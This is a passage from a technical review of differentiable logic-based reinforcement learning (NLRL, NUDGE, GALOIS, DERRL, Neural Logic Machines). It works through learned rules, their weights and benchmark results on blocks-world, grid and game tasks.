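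Success rates this low mean that a bad initialisation can prevent the program from finding the right rules. Evans and Grefenstette recommend running it many times, perhaps 100, and keeping the run with the lowest training error. This is practical with a handful of labelled examples, but less so in reinforcement learning, where every run needs its own experience of the environment.

∂ILP's tolerance for errors in its training data is more encouraging for reinforcement learning, where a good move can be followed by a bad outcome. Its test error stayed below 0.01 in five of the six tasks tested with 10% of the training labels wrong.

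Evans and Grefenstette call the need for templates the key weakness of their system and others like it. They tried generating templates automatically, from simple to complex, but this took a massive amount of computation. *A Critical Review of Inductive Logic Programming Techniques for Explainable AI* (2021) describes a later system, dNL-ILP, which learns rules with recurrent neural networks and without restrictive templates. In *ANDRE*, Sharifi, Wei and Fallah (2026) replace both the templates and the fixed logical operations with attention, a neural mechanism for weighting inputs. They report that their method finds the correct rules even when a moderate number of labels are wrong. They tested it on rule-learning benchmarks, knowledge bases and synthetic data, so the results don't show how well it would learn from reward.

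### From labels to reward

∂ILP has to be told which conclusions are correct. An agent that stacks blocks has no such labels, because nobody tells it whether move(d,c) was the right move in a given state. In NLRL, Jiang and Luo treat the actions themselves as predicates to learn and train the rules with a standard policy-gradient update:

```
θ ← θ + α · A · ∇ log π(a|s)
```

Here θ stands for the parameters behind the rule weights, α is a small step size, and π(a|s) is the probability the policy gave to the action it took. The advantage A measures how much better the outcome was than expected. If A is positive, the update raises the weights of the rules that supported the action, which makes the action more probable in that state. The gradient passes back through the decoder and every step of deduction, so it also reaches rules for invented predicates that contributed only indirectly.

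During training, a small neural network with one hidden layer of 20 units estimates the expected return. The trained agent doesn't need this network to act, so its policy stays readable.

The deduction is a modified version of ∂ILP:

```
f⁰(e₀) = e₀
fᵗ(e₀) = g( fᵗ⁻¹(e₀) )
g(e)   = e₀ + ⊕ₙ Σⱼ w[n,j] · h[n,j](e)
```

The vector e₀ contains the facts from the encoder, and t counts the steps. Each learned predicate has one or more slots, numbered n, and each slot has candidate rules, numbered j. h[n,j](e) is the result of applying one candidate once. The weights w within a slot add up to 1, so the program takes a weighted average of the candidates' results. It then combines a predicate's slots with the probabilistic sum. If one slot gives a move the value 0.5 and another gives it 0.6, the move gets 0.5 + 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8.

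Unlike ∂ILP, NLRL assigns weights to single candidates instead of pairs. With two slots and 50 candidates in each, NLRL needs 100 weights where ∂ILP would need 2,500. All of Jiang and Luo's experiments used less than 10 GB of memory. Evans and Grefenstette had also considered single weights but found them much less effective on their labelled tasks. Jiang and Luo report that NLRL's performance was stable across random seeds, so the problem may not arise in tasks as simple as theirs.

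NLRL also adds the original facts e₀ at every step, whereas ∂ILP merges each result with the previous valuation. Repeating a deduction therefore no longer inflates its value, so above(c,a) in the earlier example would stay at 0.50.

People still have to supply templates. Jiang and Luo use the same four invented predicates in every task, two with one argument and two with two arguments. The action templates vary between tasks, and they say that an exhaustive search finds good ones easily. In the STACK task, where the agent must gather all the blocks into one column, the template lets the rule for move(X,Y) have one extra variable and use the invented predicates.

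### A policy worked through by hand

After training on STACK with four blocks, the agent had learned these rules, printed with their weights:

```
0.964: pred1(X,Y) ← on(X,Z), top(Y)
0.970: pred2(X)   ← on(X,Y), isFloor(Y)
0.923: pred4(X,Y) ← pred2(X), pred1(Y,X)
0.960: pred3(X)   ← on(X,Y), pred1(Y,X)
0.903: move(X,Y)  ← pred3(Y), pred4(X,Y)
```

Take the familiar arrangement in which c is on b, b is on a, and d stands alone. One move, d onto c, completes the task. The encoder gives on(c,b), on(b,a), top(c), top(d) and the other true facts a value of 1, and deduction proceeds from the simplest predicates upwards:

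```
pred1(b,c) = 0.964        (b rests on a, and c is a top block)
pred1(c,d) = 0.964        (c rests on b, and d is a top block)
pred2(d)   = 0.970        (d is on the floor)
pred3(c)   = 0.960 × 1 × 0.964     = 0.925
pred4(d,c) = 0.923 × 0.970 × 0.964 = 0.863
move(d,c)  = 0.903 × 0.925 × 0.863 = 0.721
```

No other move gets a value from these rules. The losing candidates also have small weights, but the printed policy leaves them out. The values add up to 0.721, so the decoder divides the remaining 0.279 equally among the 25 moves, adding about 0.011 to each. The agent therefore moves d onto c with a probability of about 0.73.

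In plain English, the policy is to put a loose block from the floor on top of a column at least two blocks high. Working this out from the rules takes some effort because the invented predicates have no helpful names, and Jiang and Luo say that pred1 has no meaningful interpretation. The predicate pred3 identifies the top of a column with at least two blocks. The predicate pred4 identifies the loose block using two arguments, though Jiang and Luo give a simpler rule that would do the same with one.

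The choice of decoder matters a lot in this calculation. The value of move(d,c) is a product of six weights, because pred1 is used twice. If every weight were 0.5, the value would be about 0.016. Plain division by the sum would still give the move a probability of 1 if no other rule supported a different move, so training would not push the weights to choose clearly between these rules and their competitors. With NLRL's decoder, the probability would be 0.055.

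Raising the weights stops helping once the values of the moves add up to 1. Suppose b is on a, and both c and d are loose. The rules give move(c,b) and move(d,b) 0.721 each, and both are good moves. Because the sum, 1.44, is more than 1, the decoder divides each value by it and gives each move a probability of one half. Higher weights would not change these probabilities. Weights closer to 1 help only in the last state before the column is finished, which may be why the printed weights stopped between 0.90 and 0.97.

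The learned rules do not cover the state in which all four blocks are on the floor. pred3 holds only if some block rests on another, so in this state no block satisfies it, every move has a value of 0, and the agent picks one of the 25 moves at random. Jiang and Luo acknowledge this flaw. It matters because STACK training always starts in this state, so the rules do not guide the first move.

The cost of the gap can be worked out from the printed weights. The following arithmetic is not in Jiang and Luo's paper, and it ignores the losing candidates:

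- At the start, 12 of the 25 moves put one block on another, and the other 13 change nothing. The agent needs 25/12 ≈ 2.08 moves on average to get a column of two.
- With one column of two and two loose blocks, the next move is always a good one, so this stage takes 1 move.
- The last stage takes 1/0.732 ≈ 1.37 moves if mistakes do no harm. But two of the random moves take c off the column. Moving c onto d is the worse mistake, because it leaves two columns of two and no loose block, so again no rule applies. Counting the time to recover, the average is about 1.48 moves.

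The total is about 4.57 moves instead of the optimal 3. With a penalty of 0.02 per move, the expected return is 0.909. Jiang and Luo measured 0.910, against an optimum of 0.940. The missing rule for the first move accounts for about 0.022 of the shortfall and the uncertain last move for about 0.010. Someone who had only the printed rules could therefore have found the flaw and predicted how much it lowers the return without running the agent. The comparison network reached the optimum from the same start, but it has no readable rules from which to make such a prediction.

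### Larger problems and new starting points

Jiang and Luo trained on three block tasks: UNSTACK, which is to put every block on the floor, STACK, and ON, which is to put block a on block b. They then tested the same policies on more blocks without retraining. The table gives the average return over 500 runs:

| Task | Blocks | NLRL | Neural network | Random moves | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
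| UNSTACK | 4 (training) | 0.937 | 0.940 | −0.807 | 0.940 |
| | 5 | 0.915 | −0.980 | −0.948 | 0.920 |
| | 6 | 0.891 | −0.980 | −0.980 | 0.900 |
| | 7 | 0.868 | −0.980 | −0.980 | 0.880 |
| STACK | 4 (training) | 0.910 | 0.940 | −0.292 | 0.940 |
| | 5 | 0.891 | −0.980 | −0.718 | 0.920 |
| | 6 | 0.856 | −0.980 | −0.905 | 0.900 |
| | 7 | 0.828 | −0.980 | −0.973 | 0.880 |
| ON | 4 (training) | 0.915 | 0.920 | −0.837 | 0.920 |
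| | 5 | 0.890 | −0.980 | −0.949 | 0.900 |
| | 6 | 0.865 | −0.980 | −0.975 | 0.880 |
| | 7 | 0.844 | −0.980 | −0.980 | 0.860 |

The environment stops a run after 50 steps, and a return of −0.980 means the agent never finished. The network failed this way in every run with more than four blocks. It also failed on small changes to the training problem. When the top two blocks of the UNSTACK column were swapped, the network's return fell from 0.940 to −0.940, while NLRL still scored 0.936. Random moves sometimes did better than the network, probably because an illegal move leaves the state unchanged. A network that gives an illegal move a very high probability will repeat it until the run ends, whereas a random agent eventually tries another move.

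NLRL stays close to the optimum throughout, but its shortfall grows with the number of blocks. It grows most in STACK, reaching 0.052 with seven blocks. Returns in STACK also vary more with seven blocks than with four, with standard deviations of 0.179 and 0.033. The gap in the rules probably contributes, since an agent with two or more columns and no loose block has to move at random until it frees one.

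The fourth task, cliff-walking, takes place on a 5 × 5 grid. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right corner without stepping on the cliff between them. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for falling and −0.02 for any other step. In a windy version, the agent has a 10% chance of moving down, whatever action it takes.

| Start or grid | NLRL, calm | Network, calm | Best, calm | NLRL, windy | Network, windy | Best, windy |
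|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom left (training) | 0.862 | 0.877 | 0.880 | 0.663 | 0.649 | 0.769 |
| Top left | 0.749 | −0.980 | 0.840 | 0.726 | 0.836 | 0.837 |
| Top right | 0.809 | −0.980 | 0.920 | 0.834 | 0.919 | 0.920 |
| Centre | 0.859 | −0.917 | 0.920 | 0.672 | 0.859 | 0.868 |
| 6 × 6 grid | 0.841 | −0.934 | 0.860 | 0.345 | −1.110 | 0.748 |
| 7 × 7 grid | 0.824 | −1.122 | 0.840 | 0.506 | −1.161 | 0.716 |

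The rules for the calm grid again account for most of NLRL's shortfall. They move the agent up if it is in the bottom row, right if it is in any other row, and down if it is in the last column. The rule for moving right still applies in the last column, so the agent spends about half its moves there bumping into the wall. It has to go down only one square from the training start but four from either top corner, which wastes about four moves. Those wasted moves account for 0.08 of the measured shortfall, which is 0.09 from the top left and 0.11 from the top right.

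This policy also shows that a rule with a modest weight isn't necessarily unreliable. The action "down" has two rules, with weights of 0.561 and 0.411. Both tell the agent to go down if it is in the last column, but the second does so through an invented predicate. Their combined weight is 0.972, so the agent is highly confident about going down.

### How much the comparison shows

The windy results complicate the claim that neural networks only memorise a route. The network came within 0.01 of the optimum and beat NLRL from both top corners and the centre. With the same two hidden layers, it had failed from all three positions in the calm grid. Wind may have helped by exposing the network to far more of the grid in training, since it makes walking along the cliff edge risky and keeps knocking the agent off course. If so, much of the network's failure in the calm grid came from the narrow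 range of situations it had trained on.

NLRL also had trouble with wind. On the slightly larger 6 × 6 grid, its average return fell to 0.345, with a standard deviation of 0.736, as one would expect if the agent often fell off the cliff despite its readable rules.

The network did even worse on the larger grids, but there it lacked information that NLRL had. Its only input was the agent's coordinates, which did not show that the grid had grown. On the training grid, NLRL received the fact last(4), which identifies the last column, and it presumably received an updated fact on the larger ones. The network's return of −1.122 on the calm 7 × 7 grid fits this explanation, because repeating the training route (one square up, four right and one down) on a larger grid ends in the cliff, for a return of about −1.12.

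The block tasks have a similar problem. The network's 343 inputs include 147 for blocks e, f and g, which did not exist in training. These inputs were always 0, so their 2,940 first-layer weights never received a gradient. Seven blocks also allow 64 moves instead of 25, and a network with a separate output for each move can't have learned anything about the 39 new ones. A network of this design therefore couldn't be expected to handle the larger problems, however well it was trained.

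Jiang and Luo gave the network one advantage by using the best of its five training runs but only the first run of NLRL. Because they chose the network's best run by its performance in the training environment, the choice helped the network where it was already ahead and did little for its performance elsewhere.

A stronger baseline would have been a network that received the same logical facts and trained from many starting arrangements. Jiang and Luo mention one candidate, Neural Logic Machines, which use neural networks to approximate logical deduction, but they did not test it. They concede that this system scales better than theirs, though they say it is unclear how to interpret its policies.

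## Finding good rules among too many candidates

NLRL could consider every rule that fit its templates because its tasks had only a few predicates. A larger vocabulary makes this much harder. With p two-argument predicates and v variables, a program can form p × v² atoms, and a rule's body is a selection from these atoms:

| | 5 predicates, 3 variables | 10 predicates, 4 variables |
|---|---|---|
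| Possible atoms | 45 | 160 |
| Two-atom bodies | 990 | 12,720 |
| Three-atom bodies | 14,190 | 669,920 |

These numbers are for a single action. Some of the bodies differ only in their variable names, and others are contradictory, such as those containing both on(X,Y) and on(Y,X), but a program has to detect these bodies before it can discard them.

With too many candidate rules, memory runs out first. Over ten objects, a rule with four variables has 10⁴ = 10,000 groundings. As Delfosse and colleagues describe it, NUDGE stores an index with one entry for each combination of a rule, a fact, a choice of objects for the body's variables and a position in the body. Ten two-argument predicates over ten objects yield 1,000 facts, so a three-atom rule needs 1,000 × 10,000 × 3 = 30 million entries. At eight bytes per entry, that is 240 MB, and about 160 such rules would fill a 40 GB graphics card.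 Most entries are zeros, because a rule about jumping can only derive a jump. But even without the zeros, the 669,920 candidates would have 6.7 billion ground rules.

The training signal also gets weaker as the number of candidates grows. A softmax over C untrained candidates gives each a share of about 1/C. If only one candidate is right in some state, the gradient for its weight is its share times one minus its share. This is 0.09 with 10 candidates, 0.001 with 990 and 0.0000015 with 669,920. Optimisers such as Adam, which NUDGE uses, can rescale small gradients, but this doesn't identify which rules led to a reward. If a jump leads to a reward, the update favours every candidate that supported jumping in that state. With hundreds of thousands of candidates, many will have supported it by coincidence. The agent needs varied experience to separate these from the good rules, but it acts almost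 at random at first because its policy averages good and bad rules.

### Fixing the shape in advance

The templates in ∂ILP and NLRL limit rule bodies to two atoms, which reduces the larger example from 669,920 candidates to 12,720. This assumes someone can guess roughly what a good rule looks like. Longer conditions also have to be split. In the platform game Getout, NUDGE's rule for fetching a key has four conditions: O1 is the agent, O2 is the key, the agent has no key yet, and the key is to the right. Two-atom rules would need two invented predicates to express this, and neither would have a meaningful name.

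A program sketch fixes more than the shape of single rules. It is an outline of a whole program, written by a person, with gaps for the learner to fill. Cao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *GALOIS*, use a loop with three gaps:

1. "Where" selects an object to go to, such as a key or a box.
2. "How" selects the direction of the next step, and repeats until the agent arrives.
3. "What" selects what to do with the object.

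Each gap has its own weighted rules, which the system trains by policy gradient, much as NLRL does. The rules for "how" refer only to the object's position relative to the agent, so facts about locks and colours don't enlarge that search. Dividing 45 atoms equally among the three gaps would leave 1,365 three-atom bodies to consider instead of 14,190.

Cao and colleagues tested the system in MiniGrid, a family of grid worlds that includes DoorKey. BoxKey is a version with the key inside a box, and in MultiRoom the agent passes through coloured doors in an order that changes from episode to episode. They compared it with several neural agents, including PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. One version of PPO received the environment's ordinary observations and another received the same logical facts as GALOIS.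 The table gives average returns:

| Task | Grid | PPO, ordinary input | PPO, facts | GALOIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 8 × 8 (training) | 0.919 | 0.958 | 0.963 |
| | 20 × 20 | 0.211 | 0.768 | 0.966 |
| BoxKey | 8 × 8 (training) | 0.643 | 0.714 | 0.975 |
| | 20 × 20 | 0.124 | 0.874 | 0.987 |
| MultiRoom | 8 × 8 (training) | 0.002 | 0.236 | 0.663 |
| | 20 × 20 | 0.001 | 0.078 | 0.519 |

Jiang and Luo's experiments did not include this comparison. A network given logical facts handles larger grids far better than one without them, and Cao and colleagues point out that this contradicts Jiang and Luo's conclusion that neural agents fail when the size of the environment changes. Much of the transfer therefore comes from the facts, although the learned program still does better in every row of the table.

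The program has a larger advantage when the logic of the task changes. In a variant of BoxKey, the key lies outside the box, so the agent no longer needs to open the box. GALOIS scored 0.976, PPO 0.126, and the best of the other agents 0.476. GALOIS did well because one of its learned rules sends the agent to the box only if it has no key and can't see one.

The drawback is that the sketch already contains a general plan. All four of Cao and colleagues' tasks consist of walking to objects and using them, which is what their sketch describes, so the tasks don't test their claim that redesigning it for a very different environment is effortless. The "how" part also runs until the agent arrives. This works in a grid where nothing else moves, but an agent that has to dodge enemies must be able to change its goal on the way. People also have to write the code that produces the facts for each new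 domain.

### Weights on atoms instead of rules

Hazra and De Raedt's system, DERRL, reduces the number of weights by giving each atom a probability of belonging to the rule's body, instead of listing whole rules. It needs 2m weights for m atoms, so 160 atoms need 320 weights, while a list of two-atom rules would need 12,720. Its rule bodies can also be longer than two atoms.

At each step, DERRL randomly includes or excludes each atom according to its probability. Suppose it includes top(X), which has a probability of 0.8, and top(Y), which has a probability of 0.7. The rule's value is the sum of the probabilities of the included atoms that are true, minus the number of included atoms, plus 1, with a minimum of 0. If both atoms are true, the value is 0.8 + 0.7 − 2 + 1 = 0.5. If either is false, the value is 0. When the rule leads to good moves, the policy gradient increases both probabilities.

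The user can also declare that certain atoms should not appear together. For the blocks world, Hazra and De Raedt wrote six such constraints. One excludes top(X) with on(Y,X), because nothing can rest on a top block. Training adds a penalty equal to the product of the two atoms' probabilities, so probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7 add a penalty of 0.56, and there is no penalty if either probability is 0. Without the constraints, learning was slower and the rules contained redundant atoms.

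Separate probabilities for each atom cannot represent a choice between two whole rules. The blocks world needs one rule for moving a block to the floor and another for moving it to its goal. If a single set of probabilities had to cover both, DERRL would often sample a mixture, such as isFloor(Y) with goal_on(X,Y). DERRL therefore learns each rule separately, and the user must choose in advance how many rules an action may have.

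The table shows some of the average rewards. The graph network is a neural network designed for data about objects and their relations.

| Test | DERRL | NLRL | Graph network | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks world, training | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| New arrangement | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| More blocks | 0.92 | 0.51 | −0.20 | −0.21 |
| New goal | 0.96 | 0.45 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
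| DoorKey, training | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| More keys and doors | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

DERRL also needed about a tenth of NLRL's computing time per episode. But NLRL does much worse here than in Jiang and Luo's experiments, where it scored 0.844 on a very similar task with seven blocks. In Hazra and De Raedt's paper, one of the rules NLRL learned moves X onto its goal block without checking that the block is free. Jiang and Luo's agent evidently learned something better, so part of the gap probably comes from differences in templates or training.

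DERRL's rules are simple, with no invented predicates or recursion, so they cannot define a relation such as above(X,Y) for columns of arbitrary height.

### Using a trained network as a guide

NUDGE starts with a neural agent that already plays well and looks for rules that agree with it. The search proceeds separately for each action:

1. Start with a basic rule, such as jump(agent) ← type(O1,agent), type(O2,enemy).
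2. Make many copies of the rule, each with one more atom in its body.
3. Score every copy by how well it agrees with the neural policy.
4. Keep the k best copies and return to step 2.

After a fixed number of rounds, the rules the program extended become the candidates for training. People write declarations that restrict which atoms step 2 may add. In Getout, for example, a rule can use "type" twice and each of the other five predicates once.

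This procedure examines very few of the possible rules. With 160 atoms, an empty starting body and k = 3, it scores 160 rules in the first round, 3 × 159 in the second and 3 × 158 in the third. The total is 1,111 rules, compared with 669,920 possible three-atom bodies. The procedure can miss a good rule if its first atom or two look unpromising on their own.

Delfosse and colleagues define the score of a rule R as follows:

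```
score(R) = (1/N) · Σₛ π_neural(s) · π_R(s)
```

The sum is over states s that the neural agent has visited. π_neural(s) is the neural policy's list of action probabilities, and π_R(s) is the list from a policy whose only rule is R. Their dot product multiplies the two probabilities of each action and adds up the results. N measures how often the rule's body holds over all states and all choices of objects.

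An invented example shows why N is necessary. Suppose the neural agent has visited 100 states. An enemy was close in 20 of them, and there it jumped with probability 0.9. In the other 80 it jumped with probability 0.1. For simplicity, assume that a rule contributes nothing in states where it doesn't apply:

| Rule for jumping | States where it applies | Sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is an enemy | 100 | 20 × 0.9 + 80 × 0.1 = 26 | 0.26 |
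| There is an enemy close by | 20 | 20 × 0.9 = 18 | 0.90 |

Without N, the vague rule would score higher, 26 to 18. With N, the score is the average probability that the neural policy gives to the rule's action when the rule applies, so it ignores how often a rule is useful. A third rule that applied in only two states, where the neural agent jumped with probability 0.95, would score higher than both.

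The simplifying assumption matters because the logic policy, as printed, ends with a softmax, which makes all actions equally probable when no rule applies. With four actions, each such state would add 1/4 to the sum, and dividing by N would then strongly favour rules that almost never apply. The actual program presumably avoids this.

The quality of the search also depends on how often the neural agent used an action. If it never jumped, every rule for jumping gets the same score and the search becomes random.

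### Training the weights

The search provides candidates, and reward then determines their weights. NUDGE uses several sets of weights and applies a softmax to each, so that after training each set ideally selects one rule. For Getout, it had ten candidates and five sets. As in NLRL, a separate network, here called the critic, estimates the expected return v(s) during training. After each step, NUDGE computes

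```
δ = r + γ · v(s′) − v(s)
W ← W + δ · ∇ ln π(a|s)
```

where s′ is the next state, γ is 0.99, and the learning rate is left out. Suppose the agent picks up the key, receives no reward for it, and the critic's estimate rises from 5 to 6. Then δ = 0 + 0.99 × 6 − 5 = 0.94, so the weights of the rules behind the move go up. The critic can come from the trained neural agent.

In Getout, the agent has to get a key and reach a door while avoiding an enemy. It learned these rules (in simplified notation):

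```
0.574: jump  ← enemy(E), closeby(agent,E)
0.315: left  ← key(K), not_have_key(agent), on_right(agent,K)
0.291: right ← key(K), not_have_key(agent), on_left(agent,K)
0.296: left  ← door(D), have_key(agent), on_left(D,agent)
0.562: right ← door(D), have_key(agent), on_left(agent,D)
```

They are much easier to read than NLRL's rules for stacking blocks, because every predicate has a meaningful name. The rules for 3Fishes are less convincing. In this game, the agent is a fish that should eat a smaller fish and avoid a bigger one. Delfosse and colleagues added labels such as "to eat" and "to dodge" to the actions. But one rule labelled "up to eat" applies when the other fish is bigger than the agent, and "right to eat" applies when the smaller fish is on the left. These may be misprints. If not, the labels make the policy look more sensible than it is.

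### How well NUDGE plays

The third game is Loot, where the agent collects keys and opens chests of the same colour. Delfosse and colleagues also tested four variants. Getout+ has a larger world and five enemies, 3Fishes-C makes colour matter instead of size, Loot-C changes the colours of the chests, and Loot-hard adds an exit that the agent must reach at the end. These are the average returns, where they give a number:

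| Game | Random | NUDGE's rules, all weights 1 | Neural PPO | NUDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getout | −22.5 | 11.59 | | 17.86 |
| 3Fishes | −0.73 | −0.24 | | 0.05 |
| Loot | 0.57 | 0.51 | | 5.66 |
| Getout+ | −22.5 | | −20.88 | 3.60 |
| 3Fishes-C | −0.64 | | −0.37 | 3.26 |
| Loot-C | 0.56 | | 0.83 | 5.63 |
| Loot-hard | 1.2 | | 8.4 | 9.2 |

The NUDGE paper plots the neural agent's results for the three original games as learning curves. It reports that NUDGE did better in 3Fishes, varied less in Getout and learned faster in Loot, where it needed 800,000 steps and the neural agent needed 5 million. The 800,000 steps exclude training the neural agent that guided NUDGE's search.

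Fixing every weight at 1 hurts performance in all three games, and in Loot it reduces the agent to the level of random play. The weights determine what the agent does when several rules apply. In the printed Loot policy, rules for going to a chest have weights between 0.73 and 0.995, and rules for going to a key have weights between 0.27 and 0.51. An agent that holds one key therefore tends to use it before fetching another, whereas with equal weights the two goals would tie. Someone who reads the rules without the weights would miss this preference.

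In the Getout+ and Loot-C variants, Delfosse and colleagues ran both agents unchanged. The neural agent did little better than random, while NUDGE kept its score in Loot-C and dropped from 17.86 to 3.60 in Getout+. A rule about "an enemy" applies to all five enemies, but a network trained with one enemy could not learn about the other four. For 3Fishes-C, they edited NUDGE's rules by hand, replacing the size predicate with a colour predicate. This shows that people can repair a readable policy, but the neural agent got no such help, so comparing its score of −0.37 with NUDGE's 3.26 does not test generalisation. In Loot-hard, the difference of 0.8 between the agents is small compared with the standard deviations of 3.2 for the neural agent and 2.0 for NUDGE.

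To test whether the neural guide helps, Delfosse and colleagues also trained agents on rules generated without it. These agents had 30 rules in 3Fishes and 40 in Loot, compared with six and eight for NUDGE with k = 1. They did worse than both NUDGE and the neural agent in every game. But a full template search would consider far more than 40 rules, so the experiment doesn't show what such a search could achieve with enough memory.

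### What the guide passes on

A neural agent can play well by relying on a shortcut. In the Atari game Pong, according to *BlendRL*, neural agents tend to follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. This works in the normal game because the opponent follows the ball. A search guided by such an agent would give a high score to a rule like "go up if the opponent is above you". Training the weights might not remove this rule, since the shortcut earns reward in training. Nor can training add a rule about the ball if the search has already discarded that rule.

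The advantage over a network is that the shortcut would appear in the policy as a rule about the opponent, which a person could delete. NUDGE's experiments did not include a guide with a known shortcut, so it is still unclear how often NUDGE inherits one and whether readers notice it.

As Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge, NUDGE is complete only relative to its vocabulary, and the neural agent that guides its search may rely on information that the rules cannot express. In Getout, the agent's inputs include how fast the key and the enemy are moving, but none of NUDGE's six predicates describes movement. If the agent jumps only when the enemy is approaching, the closest available rule is to jump whenever the enemy is near. A longer search would not find the right rule, because it isn't among the candidates.

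### Rules supplied from outside

In NUDGE's Atari experiments, experts supplied the candidate rules and NUDGE learned only the weights, so the results don't test the search. In Freeway, NUDGE scored 21.4, slightly below the 25.8 scored by DQN, a standard deep Q-learning agent. In Asterix, NUDGE scored 6,259 and DQN scored 124.5, but DQN is a doubtful baseline there because it did worse than random play, which scored 235.

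*BlendRL* later reported mixed results for NUDGE. On a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is a human player, NUDGE scored 112.1 in Kangaroo, 1.7 in Donkey Kong and −3.6 in Seaquest. DQN scored 98.4, 3.5 and 61.3 in the same order.

Expert rules are still in use. The 2026 imitation learner of Prabhakar and colleagues trains only the weights of such rules, so it cannot learn any player behavior that the rules don't cover.

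A language model can write the rules instead of an expert. In *BlendRL*, GPT-4o receives a description of the game and a set of NUDGE rules as an example, and writes the predicates and rules for the new game. Training then adjusts the weights. This avoids the search, but it assumes that the language model can already describe how to play well. That assumption is fairly safe for Atari games, which people have written about for decades, but riskier for a new task.

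Even a good source of rules may produce too many when each rule covers a single joystick movement. Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, argue that policies built from such rules become too complex to read. Their own rules, also written by a language model, choose between skills such as shooting enemies or returning to the surface, and a neural network carries out each skill. This approach needs far fewer rules, but no readable rules explain how the agent moves.

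## How far the reasoning reaches

A search can find only rules that the chosen logic can express. If the best policy in a maze depends on whether an exit is reachable, the agent must derive "reachable" from facts about which rooms connect. Whether it can do this depends on the number of deduction steps, the number of variables, and whether the logic includes negation, counting and recursion.

An agent may handle more objects of the same kind than it trained on, such as 50 blocks after training on 12. This is weak evidence that it can also handle a new kind of problem, such as sorting numbers after training only on blocks.

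### Steps, variables and operators

These rules define reachability in a graph by following one edge at a time:

```
reach(X,Y) ← edge(X,Y)
reach(X,Y) ← edge(X,Z), reach(Z,Y)
```

Suppose six nodes form a line from a to f. The first deduction step connects only neighbours, such as b and c. In the second step, the program combines edge(a,b) with reach(b,c) and derives reach(a,c). After k steps it has found every pair of nodes up to k edges apart and no others. Systems such as ∂ILP and NLRL run a fixed number of steps, so with four steps they could not derive reach(a,f), which takes five, even though both rules are correct.

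The number of nodes does not affect this limit. Four steps are enough for a graph with a thousand nodes if no two are more than four edges apart, but not for this line of six nodes. An agent can therefore pass a test with many more objects and still fail on a slightly longer chain.

Replacing the recursive rule gets further in the same number of steps:

```
reach(X,Y) ← reach(X,Z), reach(Z,Y)
```

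Each step now joins two paths that the program has already found, so the maximum distance doubles from 1 to 2, 4 and then 8 edges after four steps.

The number of variables limits how many objects a rule can compare at once. Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2024), in *Learning More Expressive General Policies for Classical Planning Domains*, give an example with keys and locks, where a key opens a lock of the same shape:

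```
opens(K,L) ← key(K,S), lock(L,S)
```

This rule needs three variables. Two are enough to express that some key fits some lock. One variable stands for a shape, and the other stands first for a key with that shape, then for a lock with the same shape. But once the second variable is reused for the lock, the formula no longer refers to the key, so it can't express that this particular key fits this particular lock.

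Without negation, extra facts can add conclusions but never remove them. Such rules cannot express "X has exactly one outgoing edge", because a second edge would have to make the statement false. "At least two outgoing edges" is possible if different variables must stand for different objects:

```
two_edges(X) ← edge(X,Y), edge(X,Z)
```

Expressing "at least five" would take six variables. In logics with a counting quantifier, an operator that means "there are at least five Y such that", X and Y are enough. Recursion lets a rule build on its own conclusions, as the reachability rules do. Without recursion, every distance needs a separate rule, so a finite list of rules only covers distances up to some maximum.

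### Neural Logic Machines

*Neural Logic Machines* (Dong, Mao and colleagues, 2019) describes a neural network whose layers imitate deduction. A Neural Logic Machine (NLM) can express negation and both quantifiers, but it has no written rules.

It stores predicates in tables of numbers between 0 and 1, which Dong and colleagues call tensors, with separate tables for each arity. The places of a predicate must hold different objects, so a relation over m objects takes m(m−1) numbers instead of m². Each layer then computes new predicates of every arity:

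1. Expansion adds an argument that makes no difference to the value. For example, it copies moveable(X) into a table over pairs (X,Y).
2. Reduction removes the last argument. Taking the maximum over that argument means "there is", and taking the minimum means "for all".
3. Permutation puts the arguments in every possible order, which makes on(X,Y) and on(Y,X) available together.
4. A small neural network combines all these values into new predicates. It uses the same weights for every choice of objects.

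Dong and colleagues illustrate the operations with rules about legal moves. In three layers, an NLM could derive them like this:

```
Layer 1:  under(X,Y)   = on(Y,X)
Layer 2:  covered(X)   = there is a Y such that under(X,Y)
          moveable(X)  = not floor(X) and not covered(X)
          placeable(X) = floor(X) or not covered(X)
Layer 3:  legal(X,Y)   = moveable(X) and placeable(Y)
```

In the arrangement with c on b, b on a, and d on its own, the covered objects are a, b and the floor. So c and d are moveable, and c, d and the floor are placeable. The four legal moves are c onto d, c to the floor, d onto c, and d to the floor, where it already is. A trained NLM may reach the same result through intermediate predicates that nobody could name.

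The number of layers in a Neural Logic Machine (NLM) limits how many deduction steps it can make. Joining two paths takes two layers, one to compare edge(X,Z) with edge(Z,Y) over all triples and one to remove Z. Each pair of layers therefore doubles the distance covered, to 2 edges with two layers, 4 with four and 8 with six. Dong and colleagues used four layers to learn whether two nodes are within four edges of each other, and eight layers for six edges. Each layer has its own weights, so a rule learned by one layer isn't available to the next, and NLMs have no true recursion.

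The largest arity, or breadth, limits how many objects the machine can compare at once. With eight predicates of each arity and a breadth of 3, the network for pairs has 64 inputs and 8 outputs, so it needs 512 weights (not counting biases) however many objects there are. But the predicate tables grow with the number of objects, and a three-place predicate over 50 objects has 50 × 49 × 48 = 117,600 entries.

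### Perfect scores with 50 objects

Dong and colleagues trained NLMs by policy gradient on three tasks. In sorting, the agent swaps two numbers at a time. In path finding, it moves from node to node towards a target. Their blocks world task is harder than Jiang and Luo's because the agent must reproduce a complete target arrangement. The agent receives a reward of 1 for finishing a task and a penalty of 0.01 for every move.

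Training starts with small problems and advances to larger ones when the agent does well enough on a test. In the blocks world, it goes from 2 blocks to 12. The comparison agent is a memory network, which looks up facts in a list and has no built-in logical operations. The table gives the success rate and the average number of moves in successful runs:

| Task | Objects | Memory network | NLM |
|---|---|---|---|
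| Sorting | 10 | 100%, 22 moves | 100%, 8 moves |
| | 50 | 90%, 986.6 moves | 100%, 45 moves |
| Path finding | 10 | 45%, 13.3 moves | 100%, 4 moves |
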